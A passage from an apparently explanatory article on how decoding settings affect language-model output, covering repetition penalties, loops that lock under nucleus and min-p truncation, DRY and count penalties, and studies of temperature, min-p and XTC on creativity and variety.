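| Pure sampling, no penalty | 121 | 38 |
| Pure sampling, penalty of 1.05 | 428 | 108 |
| Pure sampling, penalty of 1.10 | 1,600 | 222 |
| Pure sampling, penalty of 1.30 | 5,571 | 737 |

Even the mildest penalty made the vocabulary more than four times as varied as that of human writers, and stronger penalties often produced nonsense. But the vocabulary from pure sampling with this model was already slightly too varied, so there was no lack of variety for a penalty to correct.

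Penalties work much better with greedy decoding, which is what Keskar and colleagues designed theirs for. *Projected Autoregression* (2026) compares several decoding rules on a 3-billion-parameter model, using 50 prompts and texts of 150 tokens. With greedy decoding alone, distinct words made up 31% of the text and 48% of four-word sequences were repeats. Adding a repetition penalty raised the share of distinct words to 87% and removed the repeated sequences. MAUVE, which measures similarity to human writing, rose from 0.22 to 0.95, the same score as nucleus sampling with p = 0.95. Nucleus sampling reached that score with only 69% distinct words, so the penalised text may have been more varied than necessary.

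### The claim that a presence penalty brings new topics

OpenAI's API documentation, as Martínez and colleagues quote it, describes the presence penalty as "increasing the model's likelihood to talk about new topics". Box, a cloud storage company, repeats the phrase in its documentation for OpenAI's models. Sarvam AI, which sells access to language models, advises developers in *How to encourage new topics with presence_penalty* that positive values help bring in new topics or angles, and that negative values encourage a model to stay on the same topic.

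The reasoning behind the claim is that the penalty makes used tokens less likely, so the text contains more new words, and those words bring new topics.

Penalties usually make used tokens less likely. However, a presence penalty cancels out when all the likely next tokens have already appeared, and it barely affects a token the model gives a probability close to 1. Penalties also apply to tokens rather than words. The forms "harbour", "harbours" and "Harbour" may be separate tokens, in which case a penalty on one does not penalize the others. When a word is split into several tokens, the penalty also falls on unrelated words that share one of them.

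Measurements of lexical diversity support the claim that lowering the probabilities of words already used leads a model to use new ones. They also show that some of the new words are useless, since misspellings count as new words too.

A penalty on words already used can lead to new words without changing the topic. For example, the noun and adjective change in each sentence here, but the topic stays the same: "The harbour was quiet. The port was calm. The anchorage was still."

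Penalizing a word that has already appeared should usually lead the model to a synonym rather than a new topic. For example, suppose a text about a harbour has reached a point where the model gives "harbour" a probability of 0.60, the unused synonym "port" 0.30, an unused word that would open a new subject 0.02, and all other unused words 0.08 combined.

| Next word | No penalty | Presence penalty of 1 | Presence penalty of 2 | Total ban on "harbour" |
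|---|---|---|---|---|
| harbour | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0 |
| port | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| word that opens a new subject | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| other unused words | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

The penalty multiplies the probability of every unused word by the same factor, so most of the gain goes to words that were already likely. In a text about a harbour, these are mostly other words for harbours. A new subject also becomes somewhat more likely, and the effect may add up over many sentences, because the penalty lowers the probability of the words that each sentence on the old subject reuses. But the penalty itself does not favour a new subject over a new way of describing the old one.

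Function words further weaken the argument that these penalties bring new topics. Words such as "the", "of" and "and" make up a large part of any text but don't indicate its topic. A text uses most of them within a few sentences, so the penalties soon apply to them. A model that then writes "upon" or "whereas" instead is using new words without changing the topic.

Some texts have to repeat certain words to stay on their subject. An article about a lunar crater needs the word "crater" throughout. If a penalty pushes the model away from it, the alternatives are worse, because "depression" is vague and astronomers reserve "basin" for much larger features. Li and colleagues found that Wikipedia articles often repeat such words. A strong penalty makes them less likely, and at some point the model may become more likely to write about something else. This is the only way a penalty could quite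 directly cause a change of topic, but the change would come when the penalty on the right word became too large, whether or not the article had covered its subject.

### What experiments say about topics

The most relevant human judgements come from Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021), in *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*. They gave GPT-3 the first sentences of news articles and had it continue each for 80 to 145 tokens. Ten trained crowdworkers then marked the errors in every paragraph, labelling text redundant if it repeated words, meaning or a topic too much, and off-prompt if it was unrelated to the opening sentence or contradicted it.

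Without a frequency penalty, raising the temperature or p made GPT-3 repeat itself less but change the subject more, and readers marked many of these changes as off-prompt errors.

Dou and colleagues found that a frequency penalty of 1 lowered GPT-3's total number of errors at every setting of temperature and p they tried. It also reversed the ranking of those settings. Greedy decoding went from the worst, with more errors than even the much smaller GPT-2 XL, to the best, with about as many marked errors as human writing. The similar counts make GPT-3 look better than it was, because a manual check of 160 marked errors suggested that about 48% of those in its text were real, compared with 9% in the human text.

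Dou and colleagues counted redundant and off-prompt errors separately across the settings only for text generated without a penalty, so the drop in the total does not show whether the penalty brought new topics. They also broke down the errors for the best setting, greedy decoding with the penalty, where the clearest excess over human writing was in redundant errors. The claim about new topics concerns the presence penalty, which they did not test.

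Their result seems to conflict with that of Martínez and colleagues, who found text at a frequency penalty of 1 to be unusable. Length probably explains much of the difference. In a 100-token paragraph, "the" might occur five times, which would lower its logit by 5. GPT-3.5's essays on one set of topics averaged about 420 words, long enough for the penalty on "the" to reach 20. The two studies also used different models, and Dou and colleagues got their best text from greedy decoding.

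GPT-3 also repeated itself in a way that counting single words would largely miss. GPT-2 tended to repeat words and phrases, while GPT-3 kept rephrasing one idea. In one example, it advised readers to think about the task and not about productivity, then about being productive now and not about becoming more productive. Dou and colleagues saw this in text generated without a penalty. Wu and colleagues observed something similar in a case study of very long texts, where their windowed penalty reduced word-for-word repetition but the text began to repeat its meaning in other words. Their observation comes from a few examples, but it is what one would expect if a penalty mainly leads the model to use synonyms.

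No study found so far, including from 2025 and 2026, directly tests whether a presence penalty brings in new topics. The nearest studies measure something else. A direct test would involve generating texts at several presence penalties, counting the subjects introduced at each one, and having human readers judge whether the new subjects belonged there.

*Projected Autoregression* reports that adding a repetition penalty to greedy decoding raised its information density score from 6.9 to 10.1. The score rises with the number of different content words, so synonyms raise it too, and the paper attributes one of its highest scores to short, incoherent text. The paper also reports on topic drift, but only for versions of its own generation method.

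*Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) estimates how post-training changes the mix of topics by recording how many of 50 answers to the same prompt mention each topic. This measures variety across answers, so a model could score well even if each answer stayed on one subject.

*Dynamics of Spontaneous Topic Changes in Next Token Prediction with Self-Attention* (2025) analyses topic changes in a simplified attention model trained on two topics, with the tokens in each topic ranked by priority. The model can switch topics only if a lower-priority token has occurred more often than any of the higher-priority ones. Repeating lower-priority tokens can therefore make a switch possible, so a penalty that evened out the counts could make switches rarer. The theory does not cover penalties, and a real model is far more complicated, but it does not support the idea that avoiding used words moves a text to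 a new subject.

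## Whether a loop that has started can end

A loop ends when the decoding rule picks a token other than the next one in the repeated phrase. Until then, the text is known in advance because it only repeats that phrase. Chen and Wang feed this text to a model, get its next-token distributions in a single pass, and calculate exactly how likely the loop is to continue under any decoding rule, given that it has started.

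### The chance of another copy

Let Qⱼ be the probability that, with j copies already in the text, the decoding rule writes the next copy in full. A loop with k copies then produces at least m more with probability

Qₖ × Qₖ₊₁ × … × Qₖ₊ₘ₋₁

If a loop has a 0.99 probability of repeating its phrase each time, the chance of 100 more copies is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. At 0.90 per copy, the chance is about 3 in 100,000. A longer phrase gives the text more places to depart from it, so each token in a 20-token phrase needs a probability of about 0.9995 for the whole phrase to reach 0.99.

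Self-reinforcement makes Q rise as the copies accumulate. Pure sampling always leaves some chance of escape, but if that chance shrinks fast enough, the loop may never end. If the chance of escape starts at 10% and halves with each copy, the loop has an 81% chance of continuing forever. If it shrinks more slowly, from 1/10 to 1/11, 1/12 and so on, the loop is certain to end eventually.

Models differ widely in how likely they are to leave a loop. Under pure sampling, after 200 copies of a phrase, the median chance of leaving during the next copy was about 10% for Llama 3.2 3B and 0.016% for Qwen3-8B. At Qwen's rate, the loop would have a 98% chance of continuing for another 100 copies.

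Lowering the temperature also makes a loop much less likely to end. If the next token of the loop has a logit Δ above its strongest rival's, the rival is exp(−Δ/T) times as probable at temperature T. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, measured this gap in loops that GPT-2 and a small Pythia model produced by greedy decoding. In GPT-2, the median of the smallest gap within a copy of the repeated text grew from 0.36 in the second copy to 2.33 in the sixth and 3.63 in the twentieth. With a gap of 3.63, the rival is 2.7% as probable as the loop token at T = 1 and 0.07% as probable at T = 0.5.

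For long loops, Farid estimates the temperature that gives an even chance of escape within N copies as

T ≈ Δ / ln(3N / ln 2)

where the 3 is a value fitted to GPT-2. With a gap of 3.63, the result is 0.96 for 10 copies, 0.60 for 100 and 0.52 for 250. A moderate temperature will therefore end many loops eventually, but only after a reader has been through dozens of copies. Farid also tried raising the temperature when a loop began, and rolling the text back to the point where it started. Both removed exact loops from GPT-2's output, but neither gave more coherent text than the best fixed temperature.

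### When truncation removes the way out

Truncation can reduce the chance of escape to zero. If the next token in the loop has a probability of at least 0.9, nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 removes every other token and rescales the loop token's probability to 1. Chen and Wang call such a position locked.

In the following criteria, q is the model's probability for the next token of the loop, and r is its probability for the most likely other token.

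| Decoding rule | Position is locked when |
|---|---|
| Pure sampling, at any temperature | never |
| Nucleus sampling, with p above 0.5 | q ≥ p |
| Min-p, with fraction β | r < βq |
| Greedy decoding | q > r |

Nucleus sampling and min-p can lock different positions. If q is 0.90 and one rival has the remaining 0.10, nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 locks the position, but min-p with a fraction of 0.1 sets its cut-off at 0.09 and keeps the rival. With the same settings, if q is 0.85 and no rival exceeds 0.02, min-p locks the position, but nucleus sampling keeps some rivals to reach 0.9.

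A loop can end if the sampling method allows a different token at even one position in the repeated phrase. But if, from some copy onwards, every position allows only the token that continues the loop, the loop runs until the software stops it. For example, if every token of a ten-token phrase has a probability of 0.9, pure sampling usually leaves the loop within one copy, but nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 never does.

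The order of temperature and truncation also affects whether a position locks. The Transformers library applies temperature first, so a temperature of 0.7 sharpens the distribution before truncation and can lock a position at q = 0.823. By default, llama.cpp truncates first, so a locked position has only one token left when temperature is applied, and raising the temperature cannot open it.

To see how often locks form, Chen and Wang tested eleven instruction-trained models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on 150 text spans, including Wikipedia sentences, lines of dialogue and code. They repeated each span up to 200 times and counted it as locked if its last ten copies were fully locked. Depending on the model, nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 locked 71% to 100% of the spans, and min-p with a fraction of 0.1 locked 85% to 100%. Pure sampling locked none. They supplied the repetitions themselves,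 so these figures measure how hard it is to leave a loop, not how often a model enters one.

A loop that isn't locked can still reach the length limit if its chance of ending is small enough. Chen and Wang asked Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B for structured output, with a limit of 3,000 tokens and 360 answers per setting. With the developers' recommended settings, 59 of Qwen's answers and 54 of Llama's looped until the limit. At a temperature of 0.6 with no truncation, no loop can lock, but 53 of Qwen's answers and 40 of Llama's still looped until the limit. Pure sampling at a temperature of 1 reduced the numbers to 24 and 0, but Llama then produced only 47% of the items requested, compared with 66% before.

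### Penalties that grow and penalties that stop

A repetition penalty opens a locked position if it lowers the loop token's logit far enough. The useful scale is log-odds, ln(q / (1 − q)), which is 2.2 at a probability of 0.9. Subtracting a penalty d from the token's logit lowers its log-odds by at most d, so nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 stays locked whenever

ln(q / (1 − q)) − d ≥ 2.2

The presence penalty is bounded, so the log-odds of a loop token can rise beyond what it can offset. With a penalty of 1, a position still locks once q reaches 0.961, and with a penalty of 2, once it reaches 0.985. Chen and Wang found that after 200 copies the median log-odds of a loop token were between 6 and 18, depending on the model. Even log-odds of 6 correspond to a probability of 0.9975, which is above both thresholds.

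A frequency penalty over the whole text has no such ceiling, because it grows with every copy. Suppose a loop token has log-odds of 10 and nearly all the remaining probability is on words the text has not used. The penalty must reach about 7.8 to give other words a 10% chance of being sampled. At 0.1 per use that takes 78 copies, and at 0.5 it takes 16.

A short look-back window limits how large the same penalty can grow. If the software counts only the last 64 tokens, the default in llama.cpp, a word that occurs once in a 20-token loop appears at most four times in the window. With a frequency penalty of 0.5, the total penalty on that word then never exceeds 2, however long the loop runs.

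Chen and Wang added several penalties to nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 and counted the spans that stayed locked. The table has a separate column for Gemma-2-2B, the easiest model to unlock.

| Added penalty | Ten models | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88–100% | 71% |
| Presence, 1.0 | 77–100% | 19% |
| Frequency, 0.5, last 64 tokens | 56–99% | 15% |
| Mild multiplicative, last 64 tokens | 31–99% | 7% |
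| Strong multiplicative, last 64 tokens | 0–35% | 0% |
| Frequency, whole text | 0% | 0% |

Bounded penalties can still help before a loop has locked. On another set of prompts, a presence penalty of 1 reduced the number of Qwen3-4B answers with a loop from 78 to 44 out of 500.

The frequency penalty reduces looping but can make answers much worse. In the structured-output test, a penalty of only 0.1 over the last 4,096 tokens, enough to cover the whole answer, left just 6 of Qwen's answers and 7 of Llama's looping to the limit. However, the share of requested items that Llama produced fell from 66% to 43%, and the share of its JSON answers that software could read fell from 13% to 4%.

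### DRY, a penalty on continuing an earlier sequence

DRY, short for "Don't Repeat Yourself", is a sampling method that Philipp Emanuel Weidmann proposed in 2024 and that llama.cpp and several other programs for running open models now include. It penalises a token only if writing it would extend a sequence that has already occurred. At each step, the software does the following:

1. It finds earlier places in the text that match the most recent tokens.
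2. It measures how far back each match extends. A match stops at the first difference or at a sequence breaker, which by default is any token that contains a newline, colon, quotation mark or asterisk.
3. For each token that followed a match, it takes the length n of the longest match.
4. If n is at least L, it subtracts λβⁿ⁻ᴸ from that token's logit. It never penalises a breaker.

The usual settings are λ = 0.8, β = 1.75 and L = 2. Suppose the text reads "At dawn the ship left the harbour, and at dusk the ship left the", with one token per word. The last four words appeared earlier, followed by "harbour", so the penalty on "harbour" is 0.8 × 1.75² = 2.45. This would lower its probability in the running example from 0.50 to 0.08. If the decoding rule picked it anyway, the penalty on the next token of the copy would be 4.29, and then 7.50. At a match of ten tokens it would be about 70. The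 frequent word "the" receives no penalty unless it would continue an earlier sequence in this way.

Weidmann and colleagues tested DRY on 16,566 texts of up to 256 tokens from three models, using nine types of prompt. The table gives the suffix-extension rate for each method, with a minimum run of four tokens.

| Method | Steps that extend an earlier run |
|---|---|
| None | 12.4% |
| Presence penalty | 11.2% |
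| Frequency penalty | 9.7% |
| Multiplicative penalty | 8.3% |
| DRY | 6.5% |
| Ban on repeated four-token sequences | 4.3% |
| Placebo | 12.1% |

DRY reduced the rate by 47%. A placebo that penalised random tokens as often as DRY intervened had almost no effect, so the improvement comes from DRY's sequence matching and not from disturbing the distribution in general.

The human judgements are stronger evidence than the measure, because the measure counts almost exactly the event that DRY penalises, and Weidmann and colleagues chose the settings that minimised the measure on separate prompts. Three annotators compared each of 600 pairs of texts from Qwen 2.5 7B. For avoiding loops, they preferred DRY to no penalty in 48% of comparisons and no penalty to DRY in 7%, with the rest tied. They rated the two about equal on fluency and formatting. When they compared DRY with a multiplicative penalty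 of 1.15, they preferred DRY's formatting in 64% of comparisons and the other penalty's in 8%.

Much of that advantage comes from the sequence breakers. Without them, DRY repeated slightly less on formatted text, but at 28.4% of steps it penalised a token the format required, compared with 1.2% with breakers.

### The loops that DRY cannot break

Breakers also limit how strong DRY's penalty can become. Suppose a loop contains breakers and its longest stretch without one is g tokens. A match inside it can be at most g − 1 tokens long, so the penalty never exceeds

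λβᵍ⁻¹⁻ᴸ

A repeated JSON record may have a quotation mark or colon every few tokens, which keeps DRY's penalty small or at zero no matter how many copies the text contains. DRY therefore has limited effect in structured output, where Chen and Wang found most of the loops in their tests.

In one test of DRY, a colon was inserted at regular intervals into ordinary sentences, and the sentences were repeated to check which spans DRY failed to unlock under nucleus sampling with p = 0.9.

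| Tokens between colons | Largest DRY penalty | Spans still locked |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 100% |
| 3 | 0.8 | 98% |
| 4 | 1.4 | 94% |
| 6 | 4.3 | 61% |
| 8 | 13.1 | 0.2% |

When they inserted semicolons, which are not breakers, DRY unlocked all 2,843 spans.

DRY had the same limit in ordinary generation. Across 1,780 answers from three models, it reduced the number of loops from 233 to 109, and every remaining loop had at most seven tokens between breakers. It removed all the loops in prose. Loops with five or fewer tokens between breakers rose from 70 to 83, perhaps because DRY steered some texts away from one loop and they then fell into another that it could not penalise.

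Weidmann and colleagues ran their main tests at a temperature of 1 without truncation. Loops cannot lock under those settings, so the tests could not have revealed locked loops. The researchers also tested DRY at a temperature of 0.7 and p = 0.9, but reported only the average rate of repetition, which fell from 13.6% to 7.9% in two models.

Chen and Wang's remedy is a second penalty based on the number of copies rather than their length. For each candidate token, the sampler counts how many times that token has already followed the same 24 tokens, ignoring breakers. Once this count c reaches 2, the sampler subtracts 0.8 × 3ᶜ⁻² from the token's logit, which is 0.8 at c = 2, 2.4 at c = 3 and 7.2 at c = 4. In a 24-token loop, the penalty starts after about three copies and grows until the copies fill the look-back window of 4,096 tokens. The sampler applies either this penalty or DRY's, whichever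 is larger.

They tested the count penalty on structured prompts with five models, 1,800 answers per method.

| Method | Answers with a loop | Loops that ran to the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended settings | 348 | 319 |
| With DRY | 167 | 150 |
| With DRY and the count penalty | 34 | 0 |
| With the count penalty alone | 92 | 1 |

Ending the loops did not make the models finish the task. Qwen3-4B produced 34% of the requested items under the recommended settings, 41% with DRY alone, and 38% with both penalties. Some exact loops also turned into near-copies. Although the total share of repetitive answers fell, the share with no exact loop but mostly nearly identical lines rose from 8.9% with DRY alone to 12.2% with both penalties.

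All of these penalties interfere when a user asks for repetition. Chen and Wang set tasks such as copying a sentence eight times or writing the same chorus after each verse, with 160 attempts per model and method. Qwen3-4B succeeded 126 times under the recommended settings, 29 with DRY, 18 with both penalties and 76 with the count penalty alone. In other tasks that required the same long note in every record, DRY reduced the score to zero. The models added extra spaces to later copies, which broke the match and avoided the penalty.

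### Does DRY harm mathematics?

Weidmann and colleagues report that DRY does not impair reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model scored 92.1% without a penalty, 92.0% with DRY, 88.4% with a multiplicative penalty, and 81.2% with a ban on repeated sequences. DRY also barely changed scores on tests of general knowledge and conversation.

Chen and Wang found losses on smaller models, both on GSM8K and on MATH-500, a harder set of 500 competition problems.

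| Model and test | Recommended settings | With DRY | Change with count penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 94.4% | 91.9% | −0.6 points |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 83.0% | 68.8% | +0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 83.4% | 78.3% | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 50.2% | 38.8% | −1.0 |

The losses range from 2.5 to 14.2 points. Chen and Wang trace them to DRY's penalty on short matches, because a derivation often reuses the same expressions. In one problem, Qwen derived (a + 5)(b + 2) and then gave (a + 5)(a + 2) as its answer. On MATH-500, Qwen reached the 8,192-token limit on 58 of the 85 problems it lost with DRY. Llama's losses were mostly wrong final answers.

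Part of the disagreement could come from how far back DRY searched for matches, which was 1,024 tokens in Weidmann and colleagues' tests and 4,096 in Chen and Wang's. When Chen and Wang repeated MATH-500 with the shorter range, Qwen recovered 5.0 points but remained 9.2 below its score without DRY. Llama's score changed by 0.8 points, which was within the margin of error.

Harder problems are a more likely explanation, since both of Chen and Wang's models lost far more on MATH-500 than on GSM8K. Longer answers also give DRY more text to match, so it had little opportunity to lower accuracy on GSM8K if Weidmann and colleagues kept the 256-token cap from their main tests. But neither factor explains why Llama-3.1-8B lost 5 points on the same school-level problems that the 70-billion-parameter model solved equally well with and without DRY. Model size may matter, because a penalty changes the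 most probable token only if it exceeds that token's lead, and a larger model may have larger leads when it copies an expression. The most direct test would be to run a large model on the harder problems, which neither team did.

So far, the 70-billion-parameter result only weakly supports leaving DRY on by default for every task. For mathematics on small models, the count penalty alone looks like the better choice, although the only evidence for it comes from its inventors.

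### Remedies outside the decoding rule

Some methods change the model's context or parameters instead. LoopGuard deletes a repeated passage from the model's stored results. Xu and colleagues tested it on two models, with 1 and 1.7 billion parameters, using greedy decoding, and it lowered the share of looping texts from 93.5–100% to 1.3–2.7%. It usually had to intervene three to five times per text, so a single deletion seldom stopped the looping for good. Deleting stored results throughout the text, without waiting for a loop, still left 79.8% of texts looping. Xu and colleagues counted a loop only if the text ran almost to its 2,500-token limit, so their figures exclude loops that ended sooner.

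*Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (Wang, Zou and Min, 2025) describes loops in a system that explains banking software. About three-quarters of runs had a loop, and these took between 40 and 160 minutes, compared with 28 for a normal run. With five-beam search, none of 20 runs looped when the search stopped as soon as it had five finished texts, but 60% looped without that rule. The method needed five times the memory for stored results.

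Their results for individual tasks fit the distinction between bounded and growing penalties. A presence penalty of 1.2 removed the loops from descriptions of business rules, but not the loops in which the model repeated one function name or the closing line of a diagram. Training the model to prefer correct answers over versions with 2 to 16 extra copies lowered loop rates on all three tasks, from between 13% and 60% to at most 2%. Each task had only 25 to 30 test cases, and Wang and colleagues warn that new kinds of loop may require further training.

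Pruned models, which have had parameters removed to save memory, have the same difficulty. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) repeated one sentence to such a model and found that the probabilities of the sentence's tokens quickly levelled off near their maximum, so a decoding rule can do little to end the loop. The paper's remedy is further training aimed at individual tokens.

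## What sampling does to creativity and variety

A text can be free of loops and still be dull. People who raise the temperature for a story or a slogan usually want more originality, and many describe temperature as the setting that makes a language model creative. Whether it does depends on how researchers define and measure creativity.

### Creativity and the measures that stand in for it

Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2024), in *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?*, start from a common definition in research on the arts, that a creative work is new and also useful or good of its kind. They point out that if randomness alone made something creative, noise would be the most interesting thing anyone could produce. A garbled word such as GPT-3.5's "nhaturalresourcesinfrom" is new but has no value.

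Judging a text's value requires a reader, so automatic measures mostly cover novelty. Lexical diversity is how varied the words are within one text. Variety across answers is how much several answers to the same prompt differ. To measure it, researchers often convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and then compare every pair. Novelty against the training text is the share of a text's word sequences that never occur in the training text.

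These measures can move independently, as three imaginary models show.

| What the model does | Lexical diversity | Variety across answers | Novelty against the training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the same new, richly worded poem every time | high | none | high |
| Recites one of 1,000 memorised poems, chosen at random | high | high | none |
| Invents a different story each time from the same 300 words | low | high | high |

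Decoding rules affect variety within an answer separately from variety across repeated answers to the same prompt. Adding a repetition penalty to greedy decoding makes the answer's vocabulary more varied, but the model still gives that same answer every time.

Low temperatures and truncation make likely tokens even more likely, which keeps loops going and can also make the output less novel relative to the training text. Suppose a model has begun reproducing a memorised passage and gives each correct next token a probability of 0.99 and one other token 0.01. Pure sampling has a 37% chance of reproducing another 100 tokens without error, and a temperature of 0.7 raises that chance to 87%. Nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 removes the other token at every step, so the model reproduces the rest of the passage.

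### Temperature and stories

Peeperkorn and colleagues tested temperature with a single prompt, "Write a story.", and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. They sampled from the 50 most probable tokens at seven temperatures between 0.001 and 2.0 and compared the stories with the greedy one.

Peeperkorn and colleagues generated 100 stories at each temperature and measured how far each one was from the greedy story. The wording differed clearly at temperatures between 0.33 and 1, and going above 1 added little. Similarity in meaning fell slightly as the temperature rose, but the stories from high and low temperatures covered largely the same range. They conclude that a higher temperature helps someone who draws only a few stories find an unusual one sooner, but does not let the model reach ideas it could not reach at a lower temperature.

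Thirty-six people then rated five stories each, from a set of 31, on five-point scales. They compared each story with the greedy one for novelty and typicality, meaning how well it fitted the form of a story. They also judged how well its sentences held together and how hard it was to follow.

Each one-point increase in temperature raised the novelty rating by 0.31 points and the difficulty rating by 0.24, so going from 0 to 2 would increase novelty by about 0.6 points and reduce clarity by about 0.5. Temperature had no detectable effect on the other two ratings. The study is small, with one prompt and at most five stories per temperature. The raters agreed only moderately, and they did not rate creativity itself. The result fits a weak effect on novelty, with some loss of coherence, much better than it fits the idea that temperature controls creativity.

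The limit of 50 candidate tokens probably kept the stories readable at the highest temperatures. Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024) ran a harsher test in *Turning Up the Heat*, the paper that introduced min-p. They tested Mistral 7B, a small open model, on the school-level math word problems in GSM8K. The table gives the percentage it solved.

| Rule | T = 0.7 | T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 | T = 3 |
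|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | 29.6 | 17.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-k | 30.6 | 17.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 36.1 | 27.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Min-p | 35.2 | 30.9 | 18.4 | 6.2 | 0 |

For this model, coherence under most sampling rules collapsed between temperatures of 1 and 1.5. A story might stay coherent at slightly higher temperatures than a calculation, which a single wrong token can spoil.

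An example from Nguyen and colleagues shows why min-p keeps text coherent at higher temperatures than nucleus sampling does. When a sentence about a rainbow breaks off at "dispersion of", the model gives "light" a probability of 98.3%. A temperature of 3 lowers that to 34.4% and raises "water" from 0.1% to 3.4%. Nucleus sampling keeps "water" and many other words. Min-p drops every token less than a tenth as probable as "light", which leaves only "light" and "sunlight".

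### The dispute over min-p

Nguyen and colleagues report that min-p resists the effects of high temperatures and also improves the quality and diversity of creative writing. ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, selected their paper for an oral presentation in 2025.

Some of the evidence comes from GPT-4 Turbo, which compared stories from a small chat model with stories the same model wrote by plain sampling at a temperature of 1. Stories written with min-p won 52.0% of the comparisons at a temperature of 1 and 56.5% at 1.5, while stories written with temperature alone won 50.0% and 53.2%.

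The remaining results are human ratings of stories that Llama 3 70B wrote under several settings, given the prompt "Write me a creative story?" Fifty-four participants who had passed attention checks scored sets of three stories from 1 to 10 for quality and diversity. These are the average scores at the looser truncation settings, p = 0.9 and a min-p fraction of 0.05.

| Temperature | Plain sampling | Nucleus | Min-p |
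|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.96 and 7.66 | 7.67 and 7.04 | 8.02 and 7.74 |
| 2 | 7.85 and 7.57 | 7.75 and 7.66 | 7.98 and 7.96 |
| 3 | 6.83 and 7.43 | 7.11 and 7.49 | 7.57 and 7.66 |

The version of Nguyen and colleagues' paper that the conference reviewed left out the scores for plain sampling, which were a third of all the scores collected. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, found them in the data that Nguyen and colleagues had published.

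They then tested whether min-p beat each rival on each score at each temperature, for a total of 12 comparisons. Five were significant before correcting for multiple tests, but only one was afterward, the quality score against plain sampling at a temperature of 3. In written comments, more participants preferred plain sampling than preferred min-p.

The original analysis had reached a different result by pooling all settings into one test. Those settings included nucleus sampling with p = 0.1, which is close to greedy decoding and scored only about 2 out of 10 for diversity, so almost any rule would look varied in comparison.

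Nguyen and colleagues responded by adding the missing scores and running a second study with new participants, complete stories instead of short passages, and p values of 0.9 and 0.95 for nucleus sampling. They report that the second study reinforced their findings. Schaeffer and colleagues interpret the same data as another failure for min-p, because it beat its rivals only at settings where it scored lower than it did at milder ones.

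The teams also disagree about what a fair comparison is. Nguyen and colleagues compare samplers at fixed temperatures, arguing that users usually pick a temperature and keep it. Schaeffer and colleagues test the same number of settings for every sampler and compare the best results. They ran this comparison on GSM8K with nine models, each in a base and a post-trained version. In a blog post, Schaeffer (2025) reports that the sampler made little difference for 15 of the 18 and that nucleus sampling did better for the other three. With a different prompt format, min-p did better on two of them.

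Both positions fit the table of human scores. At a temperature of 3, min-p protects quality. But someone free to choose the temperature can use plain sampling at 1 and score almost as well as min-p does at that setting. The scores are also less reliable than one would expect from the number of participants, because everyone rated the same three stories for each setting. Adding readers cannot show whether three other stories would have scored as well. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

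### Removing the most probable tokens

XTC, short for "Exclude Top Choices", sometimes removes the most probable tokens, whereas truncation removes the least probable. Weidmann, who also devised DRY, proposed XTC, and it is available in llama.cpp and other programs for running open models. Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026) argue in *XTC* that in open-ended writing a model often has several good candidates and relies too heavily on the most conventional one. Truncation cannot help there, because it keeps the good candidates in the same proportions.

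XTC has two settings, a threshold τ and a probability ρ. At each step it does the following:

1. It lists every token with a probability of at least τ.
2. If the list has fewer than two tokens, it changes nothing.
3. Otherwise, with probability ρ, it deletes every token on the list except the least probable one.
4. It rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.

The software can also protect line breaks and the end token from deletion. In the ship example, the threshold matters a great deal.

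| Candidate | Without XTC | XTC applied, τ = 0.2 | XTC applied, τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| harbour | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| bay | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 |
| storm | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0 |
| night | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1 |

In a real vocabulary, rescaling also makes unsuitable tokens more probable. If XTC deletes tokens with a total probability of 0.9, each remaining token becomes ten times as probable. Using min-p to remove improbable tokens first avoids this, which may be why the combination did better than either method alone in Weidmann and colleagues' tests.

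XTC does nothing when the model is nearly certain of the next token. With τ = 0.1, no second token can reach the threshold once the first has a probability above 0.9. XTC therefore leaves names and fixed expressions alone, but for the same reason it cannot break an established loop. It can only make a text less likely to start repeating itself.

In the main test, a quantised version of Gemma 3 27B answered 24 creative prompts eight times each. With τ = 0.1 and ρ = 1, the share of distinct two-word sequences within a text rose from 0.609 to 0.689, and repeated three-word sequences fell from 8.2% to 4.9%. A further comparison of weaker and stronger settings shows that lexical diversity and variety across answers do not always change together.

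| Setting | Distinct two-word sequences within a text | Overlap in wording between answers (Self-BLEU) | Distance in meaning between answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 0.609 | 0.273 | 0.291 |
| Temperature 1.3 | 0.742 | 0.191 | 0.356 |
| XTC, medium | 0.658 | 0.225 | 0.293 |
| XTC, ρ = 0.75, τ = 0.05 | 0.770 | 0.152 | 0.352 |
| Both: temperature 1.3 and XTC, ρ = 0.75, τ = 0.05 | 0.841 | 0.113 | 0.448 |

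Medium XTC made the wording more varied, both within each text and from one answer to the next, but the answers stayed as close to each other in meaning as before. The stronger setting made the answers differ more in meaning, by about as much as a temperature of 1.3 did.

Paid raters compared 100 pairs of texts, with three of the 150 raters judging each pair. They found the XTC text more creative in 62.3% of comparisons and the ordinary text more creative in 21.0%. They rated the quality of the XTC text as equal or better in 84.4%. The ordinary texts came from plain sampling at a temperature of 1, so the study does not establish that readers would prefer XTC to sampling at a higher temperature.

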